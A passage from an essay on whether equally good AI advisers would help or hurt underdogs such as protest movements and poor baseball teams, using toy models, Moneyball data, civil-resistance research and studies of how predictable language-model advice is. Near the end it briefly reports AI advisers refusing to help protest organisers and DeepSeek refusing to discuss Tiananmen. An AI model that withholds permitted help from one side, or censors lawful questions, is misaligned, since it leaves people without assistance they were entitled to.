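Another commenter thought Kulveit had underestimated what personal AIs could do together. If their users share enough values, the AIs could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so corporations wouldn't have all the coordinating power. This is a serious objection because Kulveit's point about coordination applies even when everyone has equally good advisers. In the imaginary port dispute, the dockers' AIs could privately find out that nine in ten dockers would strike if the others did, then pick a date that suited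 them all. But much depends on the users sharing values. The dockers might want higher wages while the students marching with them want a new constitution, and ministers with a good adviser would offer the dockers a raise to separate them from the students.

### How starting skill and uptake change the result

The same advice can hurt one underdog and help another. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that a side's strength is its resources plus its strategic skill, and that the strong side has 3 more points of resources. The strong side's skill is 2, a clever underdog's is 6, a typical challenger's is 1, and the AI adviser's is 10.

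Without advice, the clever underdog has 6 points and the strong side has 5 (2 for skill and 3 for resources), so the underdog leads by 1. If both sides fully adopt the advice, each has a skill of 10 and the underdog trails by 3. The typical challenger trails by 4 without advice and by 3 when both sides fully adopt it. Relative to the strong side, advice leaves the clever underdog 4 points worse off and the typical challenger 1 point better off.

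Neither side is likely to take up the advice fully, so each side's skill rises only part of the way from its starting level to 10. If the strong side makes half of its possible gain, its skill goes from 2 to 6. If the clever underdog makes three quarters of its possible gain, its skill goes from 6 to 9. The strong side's extra resources then bring it to 9 as well, so the two sides are level.

| Underdog | Underdog's uptake | Strong side's uptake | Underdog's strength | Strong side's strength | Underdog's lead |
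| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clever | None | None | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Clever | Full | Full | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Clever | Three quarters | Half | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Typical | None | None | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Typical | Full | Full | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Typical | Three quarters | Half | 7.75 | 9 | −1.25 |
| Typical | Half | Three quarters | 5.5 | 11 | −5.5 |

So the effect of equal advice depends on how good each side already was and how much of the advice it uses. The typical challenger gains nearly 3 points if it uses the advice better than its opponent, but ends up worse off than before if the opponent uses it better.

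A clever underdog can lose its lead even if both sides act on only a small share of the advice. When they act on the same share, the difference in their skill shrinks by that share. At one quarter, the underdog's skill rises to 7 and the strong side's to 4, which is enough to make them level overall. If the strong side acted on half the advice, the underdog would have to act on all of it to keep its original lead of 1.

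Better advisers make differences in uptake more important. Suppose the adviser's level is 20 instead of 10, but the strong side still captures half of its possible gain and the clever underdog still captures three quarters. The strong side's skill is then 11, which makes its strength 14. The underdog's strength is 16.5, so it leads by 2.5 instead of being level. A small, united movement could benefit from better advisers if the government's ministers kept ignoring their adviser, but a quarrelsome movement facing a disciplined government would fall further behind as the technology improved.

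These numbers only illustrate the logic. A lead of 1 isn't a probability of winning, and moving from 4 points behind to 3 might make no practical difference if both mean near-certain defeat.

### When strategy multiplies resources

A good plan is often worth more to a rich side than to a poor one. For example, a better way of knocking on doors is worth twice as much to a party with twice the volunteers. In such cases, a side's strength is closer to its resources *multiplied* by its skill than to the sum of the two, which assumes that a good plan is worth the same to both sides.

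Suppose the strong side has twice the underdog's resources and the skills are the same as before. Without advice, the clever underdog leads 6 to 4, while the typical challenger trails 1 to 4. With full uptake, both trail 10 to 20. If only the ratio matters, the result is much the same as before, with the clever underdog losing its lead and the typical challenger gaining ground.

But partial uptake gives a harsher result. If the strong side captures half its possible gain, its skill rises to 6 and its strength to 12. The clever underdog would reach only 10 even if it used all of the advice.

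The typical challenger can also lose out if the difference between the votes each campaign wins over matters more than the ratio. For example, a challenger might have 4,000 volunteers and the incumbent 8,000, while 20,000 more people habitually vote for the challenger. If each of the challenger's volunteers wins over one extra voter and each of the incumbent's wins over two, the incumbent gains 12,000 votes on the challenger, who still wins by 8,000. If both campaigns then get advice so good that every volunteer wins over ten voters, the incumbent gains 40,000 votes and wins by 20,000. The advice made the challenger's volunteers ten times as effective and the incumbent's only five times, but it also made the number of volunteers decisive.

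A third reply to Kulveit's post makes a similar case about money. The commenter imagines that individuals, but not corporations or states, have AI advisers, and that all the advisers are equally intelligent. The richest people could still pull away, because many ways of making money work better for those who already have a lot of it, a point the commenter takes from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Unlike the lawsuit example, this argument doesn't depend on unequal computing power. An adviser might give excellent advice to both a billionaire and a docker by telling the billionaire to buy the port and the docker to look for a better job.

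Strategy can also change the resource gap. When Chavez's association called a boycott of Schenley, it could draw on millions of shoppers, and the company's land and money mattered less. A good adviser would presumably look for more such opportunities. The opponent's adviser would try to keep those shoppers or win them back, so the gap could move in either direction. The premise that the gap remains is therefore weakest in long campaigns, where the underdog has time to recruit.

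### Baseball after *Moneyball*

Professional baseball is an unusually clear test of whether spreading strategic knowledge closes the gap in how well competitors choose. *Moneyball* (2003), by Michael Lewis, describes how the low-budget Oakland Athletics kept winning because their general manager, Billy Beane, used statistics to find players other teams undervalued.

Walks were the most famous example. A batter gets a walk to first base by not swinging at enough bad pitches. Walks help a team score, but batting average ignores them. Beane hired batters who were good at getting them. Lewis then explained the method in a bestseller that every rival could read.

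Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, compared what different batting skills contributed to winning with what teams paid for them. They concluded that Lewis was right about the early 2000s. Until 2003, teams underpaid for getting on base relative to hitting for power. This suddenly reversed in 2004, the year after his book came out.

Baumer and Zimbalist's *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* (2014), which used data from 1985 to 2012 and better information about players' contracts, suggests the change was less sudden. In 2000, one extra walk per hundred turns at bat would have added about $36,000 to the expected salary of an average outfielder free to sign with any team, compared with about $125,000 by 2010.

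Players' pay also has to be compared with what their skills are worth on the field, so Baumer and Zimbalist divided each skill's effect on salary by its effect on runs scored. In the five seasons before Lewis's book was published, this ratio was about three times as high for power as for walks. In 2008–2012, it was only slightly higher for power. The return to walks had begun rising before the book came out, overshot in 2003–2007 and then fell by about 20%. Baumer and Zimbalist think the book sped up a change that was already under way.

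Ramy Elitzur, an accounting professor at the University of Toronto, studied teams' use of statistics directly. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Why the 'Moneyball advantage' is not always a home run*, only two teams used Beane's kind of analysis between 1997 and 2001, but more than three quarters used it by 2013. Its users had the greatest advantage up to 2003, and that advantage was gone by 2008. How teams valued walks over time is still open to dispute. *Moneyball Revisited* (Yashiki and Nakazono, 2021) reworks the original analysis to address a possible bias and presents its results as counter-evidence. But the studies by Hakes and Sauer, Baumer and Zimbalist, and Elitzur broadly support the premise that shared knowledge closes a gap in how well competitors choose.

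If resources decide who wins once that gap has closed, payroll should have predicted winning better after 2003. Hakes and Sauer thought it did, but Baumer and Zimbalist checked the league's official payroll figures and disagreed. Differences in payroll accounted for 30% of the variation in teams' results in 1998–2002, 26% in 2003–2007 and 17% in 2008–2012. Their estimates imply that a team with double the average payroll could expect about 17 more wins per season than an average-payroll team in 1998–2002, and about 12 more in 2008–2012.

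That is evidence against the erasure argument, but it is weaker than it looks. The differences between periods weren't statistically significant, and 17% is about what payroll had explained in 1985–1997. The high figure around 2000 may partly reflect the success of the New York Yankees, who were very rich and won unusually often in those years. The safest conclusion is that the link between money and winning did not get stronger in the decade after the secret got out.

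The link between payroll and winning may have tightened since. Paine (2025), in *Is It Getting Tougher to Build a Bad, Expensive Baseball Team?*, found it stronger in 2025 than it had been in years. From 1998 to 2025, the five highest-paying teams averaged 89 wins a season and the five lowest averaged 74, according to *Baseball's competitive balance issue, explained* (2026). That article appeared on the league's own website during negotiations with the players' union, when the owners wanted a salary cap, so the league had an interest in stressing the power of money. The highest payroll in 2025 was about seven times the lowest, according to the same article. Money could have become more important because the gap in spending grew, even if teams were choosing no better or worse than before.

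The Milwaukee Brewers play in the smallest market in the major leagues. In 2025 they had the best regular-season record, with a payroll of $124.8 million. They then lost all four games of a playoff series to the Los Angeles Dodgers, scoring one run in each. The Dodgers' luxury tax bill alone was larger than Milwaukee's whole payroll (AP, *Brewers remain undaunted about hopes of contending in the future*, 2025). The loss could be read as evidence that money wins in the end.

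A year later the Brewers beat the Dodgers in all four games and went on to win their first championship (WXPR, *Milwaukee Brewers win World Series*, 2026). Their payroll ranked 19th of 30, and that of the Tampa Bay Rays, whom they beat in the final, ranked 27th. The New York Mets had the second-highest payroll and lost more games than they won (FanSided, *These MLB playoffs prove that Rob Manfred's lockout push is built on a lie*, 2026). But the previous ten champions had all come from the 15 largest markets, and the better team can easily lose in a few short playoff series.

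Milwaukee won even though its rivals also knew the value of walks. The 2026 team had the second-most walks and nearly the fewest home runs, which fits Beane's method, but everyone had known about that method for more than 20 years. Segye Ilbo's *유커, 들리십니까?* (2026) attributes the team's success to developing young players and trading stars who had become expensive for other teams' prospects. This strategy isn't a secret either, and the Dodgers have plenty of clever analysts.

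Baseball's rules are part of the reason the Dodgers can't simply outbid everyone for such players. Players must complete six years in the major leagues before they can sell their services to any team (The Sling, 2025). For roughly the first three years, the club sets their pay, usually close to the league minimum. A poor team that is good at finding and training 22-year-olds can therefore keep them cheaply for years. Governments and movements have no equivalent rule. If a ministry could hire away the movement's best organisers whenever it liked, shared knowledge would probably favour the ministry more than it has favoured rich baseball teams.

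The baseball example also understates how much equal advice could hurt underdogs. Beane's rivals learned only one of his ideas. Teams then looked for others, such as better ways to measure fielding, and kept their discoveries secret for as long as they could. A clever poor team that lost one edge could therefore find another. If every team had the same superhuman adviser, they might all find the next idea at the same time.

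Common advice could create new openings in one way. Baumer and Zimbalist note that teams rushing to buy the same skill can overpay for it, so a general manager who ignored the fashion would do better for a while. But a superhuman adviser should anticipate the rush and tell its clients when to stop buying.

### Civil resistance after Gene Sharp

Protest movements got something like the bestseller about Beane in 1993, when Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, published *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, a short handbook written for Burmese exiles. Sharp argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of police, civil servants, workers and others, so a movement can bring a ruler down by getting enough of them to withdraw it. He urged activists to plan their campaigns carefully and listed 198 nonviolent methods, from strikes and boycotts to mock funerals. Because he didn't know Burma well,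 he wrote a general guide that people could apply elsewhere.

Activists translated the handbook into dozens of languages. Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, drew on Sharp's ideas, and some of its veterans later trained activists in other countries. But governments could read the book too, and in 2009 Iranian prosecutors cited Sharp's methods at a mass trial of opposition figures.

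The best-known figures on such campaigns come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

These successes only partly support the premise that underdogs win by choosing better. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do well largely because more people can join them. The average nonviolent campaign had more than 200,000 participants, about 150,000 more than the average violent one. Large numbers make it more likely that soldiers and officials have friends or relatives in the crowd and refuse orders. Choosing nonviolence may be good strategy, but it works by giving the movement a resource, more people, so the movement may no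 longer be much of an underdog by the time it wins.

Movements may stay nonviolent where they already have broad support or expect less repression, and those conditions would help them whichever method they used. So a violent group that switched to nonviolence couldn't count on doubling its chances of success.

Nonviolent campaigns have become much less successful. In a 2020 article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Chenoweth reported that their success rate peaked at about 65% in the 1990s and fell below 34% after 2010. Max Fisher wrote in *The New York Times* in 2022 that Chenoweth's data for the early 2020s suggested a further drop, to about one in six. That figure is much less reliable than the one for the 2010s because it covered only a couple of years, which included the pandemic.

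This decline would be the best real-world evidence for the erasure argument if governments studied the same handbook as the protesters and learned how to counter it. There are good reasons to think some governments did learn. Karrie Koesel and Valerie Bunce (2013) describe how Russia and China responded to uprisings in other countries by trying to prevent similar ones at home. After Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, for example, the Kremlin backed a loyal youth movement and tightened the rules on independent organisations. In 2014, Hong Kong's government mostly waited while protesters occupied major roads for 79 days and lost public support.

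The timing fits less well, because Sharp's handbook had been in circulation for more than fifteen years before the success rate fell most steeply. The high success rate of the 1990s owed something to the collapse of communist rule in Europe, but nonviolent campaigns also did well in the early 2000s, when governments had had years to read the book. Rulers may have needed to see several others lose power before they took the threat seriously. If so, an AI adviser could shorten the delay considerably, because a government could ask it how to respond to a new tactic within a week of the tactic first working elsewhere.

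Violent campaigns did even worse, and Chenoweth found that only 8% of them succeeded after 2010. If governments had only learned Sharp's methods, they would have become better at defeating nonviolent movements but not much better at defeating armed ones. The fall in both success rates suggests a broader cause, such as stronger states, better surveillance or more help from foreign allies. But armed campaigns usually take longer, and the data end in 2019, so they exclude some late victories. Syria's rebels, for instance, took up arms in 2011 and captured Damascus in December 2024.

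Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves, including their tactics. Recent campaigns have relied heavily on street demonstrations and made less use of strikes and other forms of mass noncooperation, which put more pressure on a government's income and supporters. Many have also had a violent fringe that gives the authorities an excuse for repression and drives away potential supporters. Sharp's handbook warned against violence and recommended plenty of alternatives to marching, so these movements had access to good general advice and didn't follow it.

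In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that organising a big march before social media took months of work, during which people learned to make decisions together and trust one another. Digital tools let a movement fill a square within days without that experience, so it struggles to change tactics when the government responds. AI advisers could make this problem worse by taking over more of the work, or could help by showing a new movement how to make decisions before it needs to.

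Participation has also fallen. At their peaks, nonviolent campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of their countries' people in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. If Chenoweth and Stephan are right that higher participation makes campaigns more likely to succeed, this drop could explain a good part of the decline in success without any change in governments' skill. But the drop could itself be partly a result of that skill, since a government that has learned to frighten, divide or distract potential protesters would face smaller campaigns.

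To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare campaigns that were similar in size and tactics but faced governments with different levels of experience with protest. The decline is consistent with the claim that equal knowledge favours the strong, but until someone makes that comparison convincingly, we won't know how much of the decline the claim explains.

Success rates can also fall because more movements try. More nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. Suppose easier organising and better advice raise the number of campaigns from 10 to 20, and the extra ones are smaller and less well prepared. If the success rate falls from 60% to 35%, the number of victories still rises from 6 to 7. An adviser that encouraged many weak movements to act could have the same effect, although people in the 13 failed campaigns might suffer badly.

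Protesters still win occasionally. They drove out Sri Lanka's president in 2022 and Bangladesh's prime minister in 2024, and protests that turned violent brought down Nepal's government in 2025. But these examples leave out the campaigns that failed in the same years, so they can't show whether the success rate has begun to recover.

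## Surprise and risk-taking when both sides are equally well advised

A side can lose to a surprise without making a mistake. Before his 1974 heavyweight title fight with Muhammad Ali, George Foreman practised against nimble sparring partners because Ali was light on his feet. But Ali leaned on the ropes and let Foreman punch until he was exhausted, then knocked him out in the eighth round, as Arreguín-Toft recounts. A superhuman adviser would presumably have warned Foreman that Ali might use the ropes. But Ali's adviser would have expected that warning, and might have told Ali to keep moving around the ring after all. If both men had such good advice, neither could count on outguessing the other, but each could still be hard to predict.

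### A game of matching approaches

A simple game gives a rough idea of how much unpredictability might help. Each side chooses a direct or an indirect approach without knowing the other's choice. The weak side's chance of winning is set at 24% if the approaches match and 63% if they differ, based on how often weak sides won in Arreguín-Toft's count of past wars.

| | Strong side goes direct | Strong side goes indirect |
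| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak side goes direct | 24% | 63% |
| Weak side goes indirect | 63% | 24% |

Suppose the weak side tosses a fair coin to decide. Whatever the strong side does, there is an even chance that the approaches match, so the weak side wins 43.5% of the time, halfway between 24% and 63%. Even an opponent who knew everything about how the weak side thinks couldn't lower its chances without seeing how the coin landed. The strong side can toss a coin too, which stops the weak side from doing better than 43.5%.

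In game theory, a *mixed strategy* means choosing at random, with odds that leave the opponent nothing to gain from guessing. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where someone who always plays rock loses to anyone who plays paper.

The right odds aren't always even. Suppose the imaginary opposition movement can strike at the port or march in the capital, and the police can guard only one of them. The movement succeeds 20% of the time at whichever place the police guard. A strike at an unguarded port succeeds 80% of the time, and a march in an unguarded capital succeeds 50% of the time. If the movement always chose the port, the police would always guard it, and the movement would succeed only 20% of the time. It does best by choosing at random, with a one-in-three chance of picking the port, because it then succeeds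 40% of the time wherever the police go.

Surprise can still happen when neither side makes mistakes. An underdog can expect it as part of an even match of wits, but it isn't a strategic edge, because both sides are choosing equally well.

The weak side's chance of winning depends on what each side can see and change. If the strong side sees the weak side's choice in time to match it, that chance falls to 24%. If an informer reveals the choice half the time, it is about 34%. But if the strong side is stuck with one approach, perhaps because of how it built its army or promotes its officers, the weak side can choose the other and win 63% of the time.

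Resources also limit surprise. If the movement had five equally good targets and the police could guard only two, they would guard the right one two times in five. If they could guard all five, the movement would gain nothing by being unpredictable. Large plans are also hard to hide, since the movement has to tell the dockers about a strike before it starts. The movement could prepare both a strike and a march and toss the coin at the last moment, but preparing both would use more of its resources.

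### What past wars can say about the game

The weak side won about 29% of the wars in Arreguín-Toft's data. If each side had chosen its approach by tossing a fair coin, the two sides would have used opposite approaches in half of the wars, but they did so in only about one in eight.

Underdogs may have won only 29% of the time historically because they chose their strategies badly. In that case, equal advice could raise their win rate to 43.5%, even though their opponents would have the same adviser. Or most of them may have had no real choice, because guerrilla war needs a sanctuary and popular support, which many underdogs lack. A strong side that knew its opponent could only fight directly would also fight directly, and the underdog would have a 24% chance of winning. If only a quarter of underdogs could choose freely, underdogs would win about 29% of the time overall even if both sides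 were perfectly advised, so we can't tell from the historical win rate which explanation is right.

The percentages in the game are also doubtful, because they are only correlations and the 63% is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 43% to 80%, so the coin-tossing result could be anywhere from about 34% to 52%, rather than 43.5%.

The strong side may also be unwilling to respond to a guerrilla campaign with an indirect strategy of its own, since in Arreguín-Toft's scheme that means attacking civilians. If it rules this out, it can only attack directly, so an underdog that can fight as a guerrilla would keep its 63% chance of winning even if its opponent knew its exact plans.

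A long war also involves a series of choices rather than a single hidden one. Arreguín-Toft describes how North Vietnam's leaders studied their battles with American troops, concluded that they would usually lose such battles, and put more resources into the guerrilla campaign. American forces then gave more attention to fighting guerrillas. Each side could see roughly what the other was doing, so success depended on how quickly it could respond. Arreguín-Toft thinks strong actors have more material capacity to adapt after a failure. Good advice might help them use that capacity sooner, which would bring the underdog's chance of winning closer to 24%.

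### Why underdogs should gamble

Underdogs can also win by luck, without choosing better than their opponents. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, used basketball and American football to work out when a weaker team should take risks. A strategy is risky in his sense if it has a large *variance*, meaning its results are widely spread around their average. The *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, measures that spread in points.

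Suppose a favourite expects to win by 10 points on average, and the margin follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the standard deviation is 12 points, the favourite loses about 20% of the time. That rises to 31% with a standard deviation of 20 points and falls to 11% with one of 8 points. The underdog needs an unusual result, which a wider spread makes more likely, so it wants to increase the spread and the favourite wants to reduce it.

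Skinner's rule for a long enough game is to choose the strategy that maximises

Z = (own average score − opponent's average score) / √(own variance + opponent's variance).

An underdog's Z is negative, so it can improve its chances by scoring more on average or by increasing the denominator. Sometimes it can take more risk without lowering its average score. A team that makes half of its two-point shots and a third of its three-point shots averages the same number of points per shot from each, but the variance is twice as large for three-pointers.

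Taking more risk usually lowers a team's average score. In another of Skinner's examples, the team makes only 30% of its three-pointers and faces an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching entirely to three-pointers cuts the team's average score by 10% and raises its variance by 90%. It should switch only if it is behind by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

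Even then, the benefit may be small. If the team is 10 points behind with 20 possessions left, Skinner's formula gives it a 2.9% chance of winning with two-pointers and 3.3% with three-pointers. Gambling is the right choice, but the team will still very likely lose.

### Who controls the luck?

The two sides' variances add together, which helps the underdog because the favourite can eliminate only its own share. Suppose each side contributes a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so the standard deviation of the margin is about 12. If the favourite became perfectly consistent, that would fall only to 8.5, and an underdog expected to lose by 10 would still win 12% of the time. If the underdog then doubled its own standard deviation to 17, it would win 28% of the time. The gamble would be worth taking as long as it lowered the underdog's average result by less than 10 points.

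However, a well-advised favourite could try to prevent the underdog's gamble. Skinner shows that a leading basketball team can sometimes gain by fouling its opponents on purpose, because free throws are worth only one point each. A team in the lead should give its opponent one certain point rather than allow a 50% chance of two. Likewise, a government that is comfortably ahead might offer the dockers a modest raise to avoid a small chance that their strike brings it down.

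An underdog's chances also shrink as the number of rounds grows. Skinner notes that the Minnesota Timberwolves had almost no chance of beating the Los Angeles Lakers in a seven-game series, but a nearly even chance of outscoring them in any given minute. An underdog with a 20% chance in each game has only about a 3% chance of winning a best-of-seven series. Skinner finds that in a very long game, a team should maximise its average score and ignore the variance.

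Evidence suggests that weak actors do better in long wars, even though a long series of pitched battles favors the strong side. The strong side loses the will to continue as the war goes on, which improves the weak side's odds in later rounds. Guerrillas can benefit from this while avoiding such a series of battles.

An adviser might have trouble persuading people to gamble. Skinner's formula counts only wins, and he points out that a coach may prefer a strategy with a smaller chance of victory because a humiliating defeat could get him fired. Dissidents risk much more. A movement might reasonably refuse a plan that raised its chance of winning from 12% to 28% if a failed uprising would put hundreds of people in prison.

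### Losing the favourite's blunders

Mistakes are also a source of luck, so good advice can hurt an underdog even if the underdog had no strategic edge to lose. Suppose a favourite would win by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8, if nobody blundered, but each side has a one in ten chance of a blunder that loses it 30 points. The underdog then wins about 18% of the time, and about half of its wins come when only the favourite blunders. If advice prevents every blunder on both sides, the underdog wins only 11% of the time, even though both sides have improved equally.

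The advice can reduce the underdog's chances even if the underdog used to blunder more often than the favourite. In this example, an underdog that blundered three times as often would have won 14% of contests before the advice and would win 11% afterwards. Its blunders rarely changed the result, because it would have lost most of those contests anyway. The underdog gains from the advice only if it used to blunder in nearly half of all contests, almost five times as often as the favourite.

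These results depend on blunders being rare and very large. Smaller, more frequent mistakes mostly change a side's average, so an underdog that made more of them would gain if both sides stopped making them. The underdog could also replace the lost luck by taking more risks. If this raised the standard deviation from 8 to 11 without lowering its average, its chance would return to about 18%.

Cautious advice would suit such an underdog poorly. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, found that when ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two business strategies, it often recommended doing both. A firm that is winning might survive that compromise, but an underdog may need to commit what little it has to one long shot.

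### Does everyone get the same advice?

A mixed strategy works only if the opponent can't predict the choice. If the ministers can ask the same AI adviser what it would tell the organisers, they might learn the plan without an informer.

Among recent studies, the one by Romasanta and colleagues is the closest to strategic advice. The researchers gave seven leading models seven business dilemmas, such as whether to make a distinctive product or compete on cost, and ran each test 50 times. On most dilemmas, nearly all the models leaned the same way. They tended to choose distinctive products over low costs, and long-term results over short-term ones. Their answers were really divided only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones.

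Changing the question didn't change the advice much. In more than 15,000 trials with different wording, ChatGPT's preference on two of the dilemmas moved by less than 2%. In more than 15,000 other trials, adding details about the company and its industry shifted its answers by an average of 11%. Nobody knows the right answer to these dilemmas, so the study can't show how often the advice was bad. But a competitor could have predicted much of the advice without knowing anything about the company.

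Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They scored the responses' similarity with software that converts sentences into numbers. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

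*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer's team compared only answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the sameness seems real. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

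They also tested one of Jiang's examples on 15 newer models, asking each for 50 metaphors about time. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, while the rest included comparisons to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Changing the prompt was enough to make the responses more varied. A movement could therefore ask for less obvious plans, though the ministry could ask for the same list of plans.

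Switching to another company's model might not help the underdog much. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies play competitive games in similar ways but differ in how they cooperate. The study didn't test whether this holds when the models negotiate in ordinary language.

A superhuman adviser might be less prone to fashionable answers, but it could still be predictable. If one plan is clearly better than the rest, the opponent's equally good adviser will find it too. The port example suggests that the adviser should recommend the better target less often because the police will expect it.

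### Using a rival's predictable adviser

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who wants to steer a person's decision and can predict what that person's AI will recommend. The adviser can then adjust its own recommendation to offset the AI's.

As a simplified example, suppose a consultant for the port's owners wants a docker to settle for a raise of exactly 4%, because a lower offer might start a strike. The consultant knows that the docker's personal AI will recommend 6%. If the docker averages the two recommendations, the consultant can recommend 2%, and the docker will settle on 4%.

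The consultant has less control if the docker doesn't always ask the AI. If the consultant knew he hadn't asked, the consultant would recommend 2% and the docker would settle on 2%. If there is an even chance that he has asked, the consultant's best recommendation is 3.6%, and the docker ends up at 3.6% or 4.8%, depending on whether he asked. Being unpredictable about using the AI therefore gives him some protection. Liu and Sinchaisri find that the adviser also has less control when it can predict only part of what the AI will say.

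Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online forecasting game with 69 people, in which a simple version of this offsetting corrected some of the errors that came from a personal AI. The offsetting improved the players' forecasts, so the game doesn't show how well it would work against people's interests. But a ministry could use the same idea to decide what to tell the dockers once it knew what their advisers were likely to say.

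Predictable advice can also help an underdog's supporters. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) notes that people can coordinate around advice they all receive, which is harder when each person's advice is private. If every docker asked the same AI when to strike and got the same date, they could all walk out without holding a meeting, but the police could also get the date by asking the AI.

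One company might even advise both the movement and the ministry. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI providers that try to get the best total result for their clients. It finds that in a one-off contest, sharing a provider can change the outcome only if that provider advises people on both sides. In one example, two people would be better off if both cooperated, but each is tempted to cheat. A provider with 90% of the clients tells all of them to cooperate, and a small rival tells its clients to cheat. The small provider's clients lose 0.4 points on average, while the large one's lose 2.3. An underdog might sometimes benefit from using an unpopular adviser, but the example assumes that everyone follows their provider's advice. And if one side could gain only what the other lost, a company advising both couldn't improve their total by telling them to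 cooperate.

### Can an AI adviser be unpredictable?

An adviser can avoid becoming predictable by choosing at random, but current models do this badly on their own. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. One of the matching player's winning options was worth up to eight times a basic prize. The player should still choose that option only half the time, since the opponent will expect it. But when the prize was largest, models that reasoned before answering chose it at least 95% of the time. People had made almost the same mistake in an earlier experiment.

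Many of the models calculated the correct odds but didn't follow them. One wrote that in theory it would toss a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose the bigger prize. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) had also found that models could work out the right mixture but failed to carry it out.

A random-number tool mostly fixes the second step. When Foster told the models what odds to use, the tool cut their average error from more than 15 percentage points to 3 or less. But in the game itself, where the models chose whether to use the tool, some often didn't. An opponent that had studied their past choices could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the six models. Foster suggests that someone who learned one user's model this way could then exploit other people who use it, though he didn't test that.

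The organisers could easily fix this weakness by asking for the right odds and rolling dice themselves. They would need the discipline to follow the result, because a leader who ordered a march on the basis of a dice roll might struggle to explain this to members who wanted a strike.

Private facts also make advice harder to predict. The organisers might know that one foreman can bring half the port out, or that the strike fund will last three weeks longer than the ministry thinks. If the ministry asked the same model for the movement's best plan, it could get a different plan from the organisers' because it lacked those facts. Romasanta and colleagues' results suggest that today's models don't always respond enough to such details, but a superhuman adviser should.

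### Keeping the questions secret

The organisers have to tell the adviser any private facts they want it to use. If they use an online service, the company may keep a record of the conversation. A court could demand the record, an employee could leak it or a government could steal it by hacking. In May 2025, for example, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, as possible evidence in *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit.

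In the game of matching approaches, if the government could read the movement's final decision, the movement's chance of winning would fall from 43.5% to 24%. The organisers could ask about a strike and a march in equal detail, then decide by coin toss, away from the computer. That would hide their choice, but the questions could still reveal who they were, and the police could arrest them without knowing which plan they had picked.

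Organisers who fear this will probably tell the adviser less. They might leave out the foreman's name and the size of the strike fund, and so get only general advice, which the ministry could get too.

They could instead run a model on their own computer, as Foster did with the three downloadable models among the six he tested. Running their own model would keep their questions away from an AI company, but the police could seize the computer, and a model small enough to run on it might be worse than the one the ministry uses. Foster also found that an opponent could exploit four of the six models, including all three downloadable ones.

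An adviser might also refuse to help the underdog. The Californian farm workers' association used civil disobedience in its 1965 strike, and an AI company might not want its product to help people break the law. The same product could help the police prepare for the protest, because that would be legal. A government can add to this disadvantage by banning a strike shortly before it starts, or by pressuring the AI companies in its own country. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, it refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

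Ministers need secrecy too. If the organisers learned which approach the government had chosen, they could choose the other one and win 63% of the time in the game. But a ministry can pay to run a separate copy of the best model on its own servers to help keep its choice secret, which a movement with four thousand volunteers probably couldn't afford.

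## The argument that weak actors gain most from advice

Keeping a plan secret helps only if the plan is good. According to the constraint argument, most challengers don't have a good plan yet. They lack good strategy more than anything else, so equal advice should help them more than it helps their opponents.

### Finding the shortage that matters

The idea of a binding constraint comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms, because a government can push through only a few at a time and many may do little for growth. They recommended finding the constraint whose easing would raise growth most and dealing with it first.

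Brazil and El Salvador both carried out major reforms in the 1990s, yet both saved little, invested little and ended the decade growing slowly. Brazil paid very high interest rates, had borrowed abroad almost to its limit, and grew faster whenever foreign money was easier to get, which suggests that a shortage of savings was holding it back. El Salvador's interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and its banks had more money than local businesses wanted to borrow. When emigrants sent home far more money than before, investment didn't rise. El Salvador lacked profitable projects, so extra savings made no difference.

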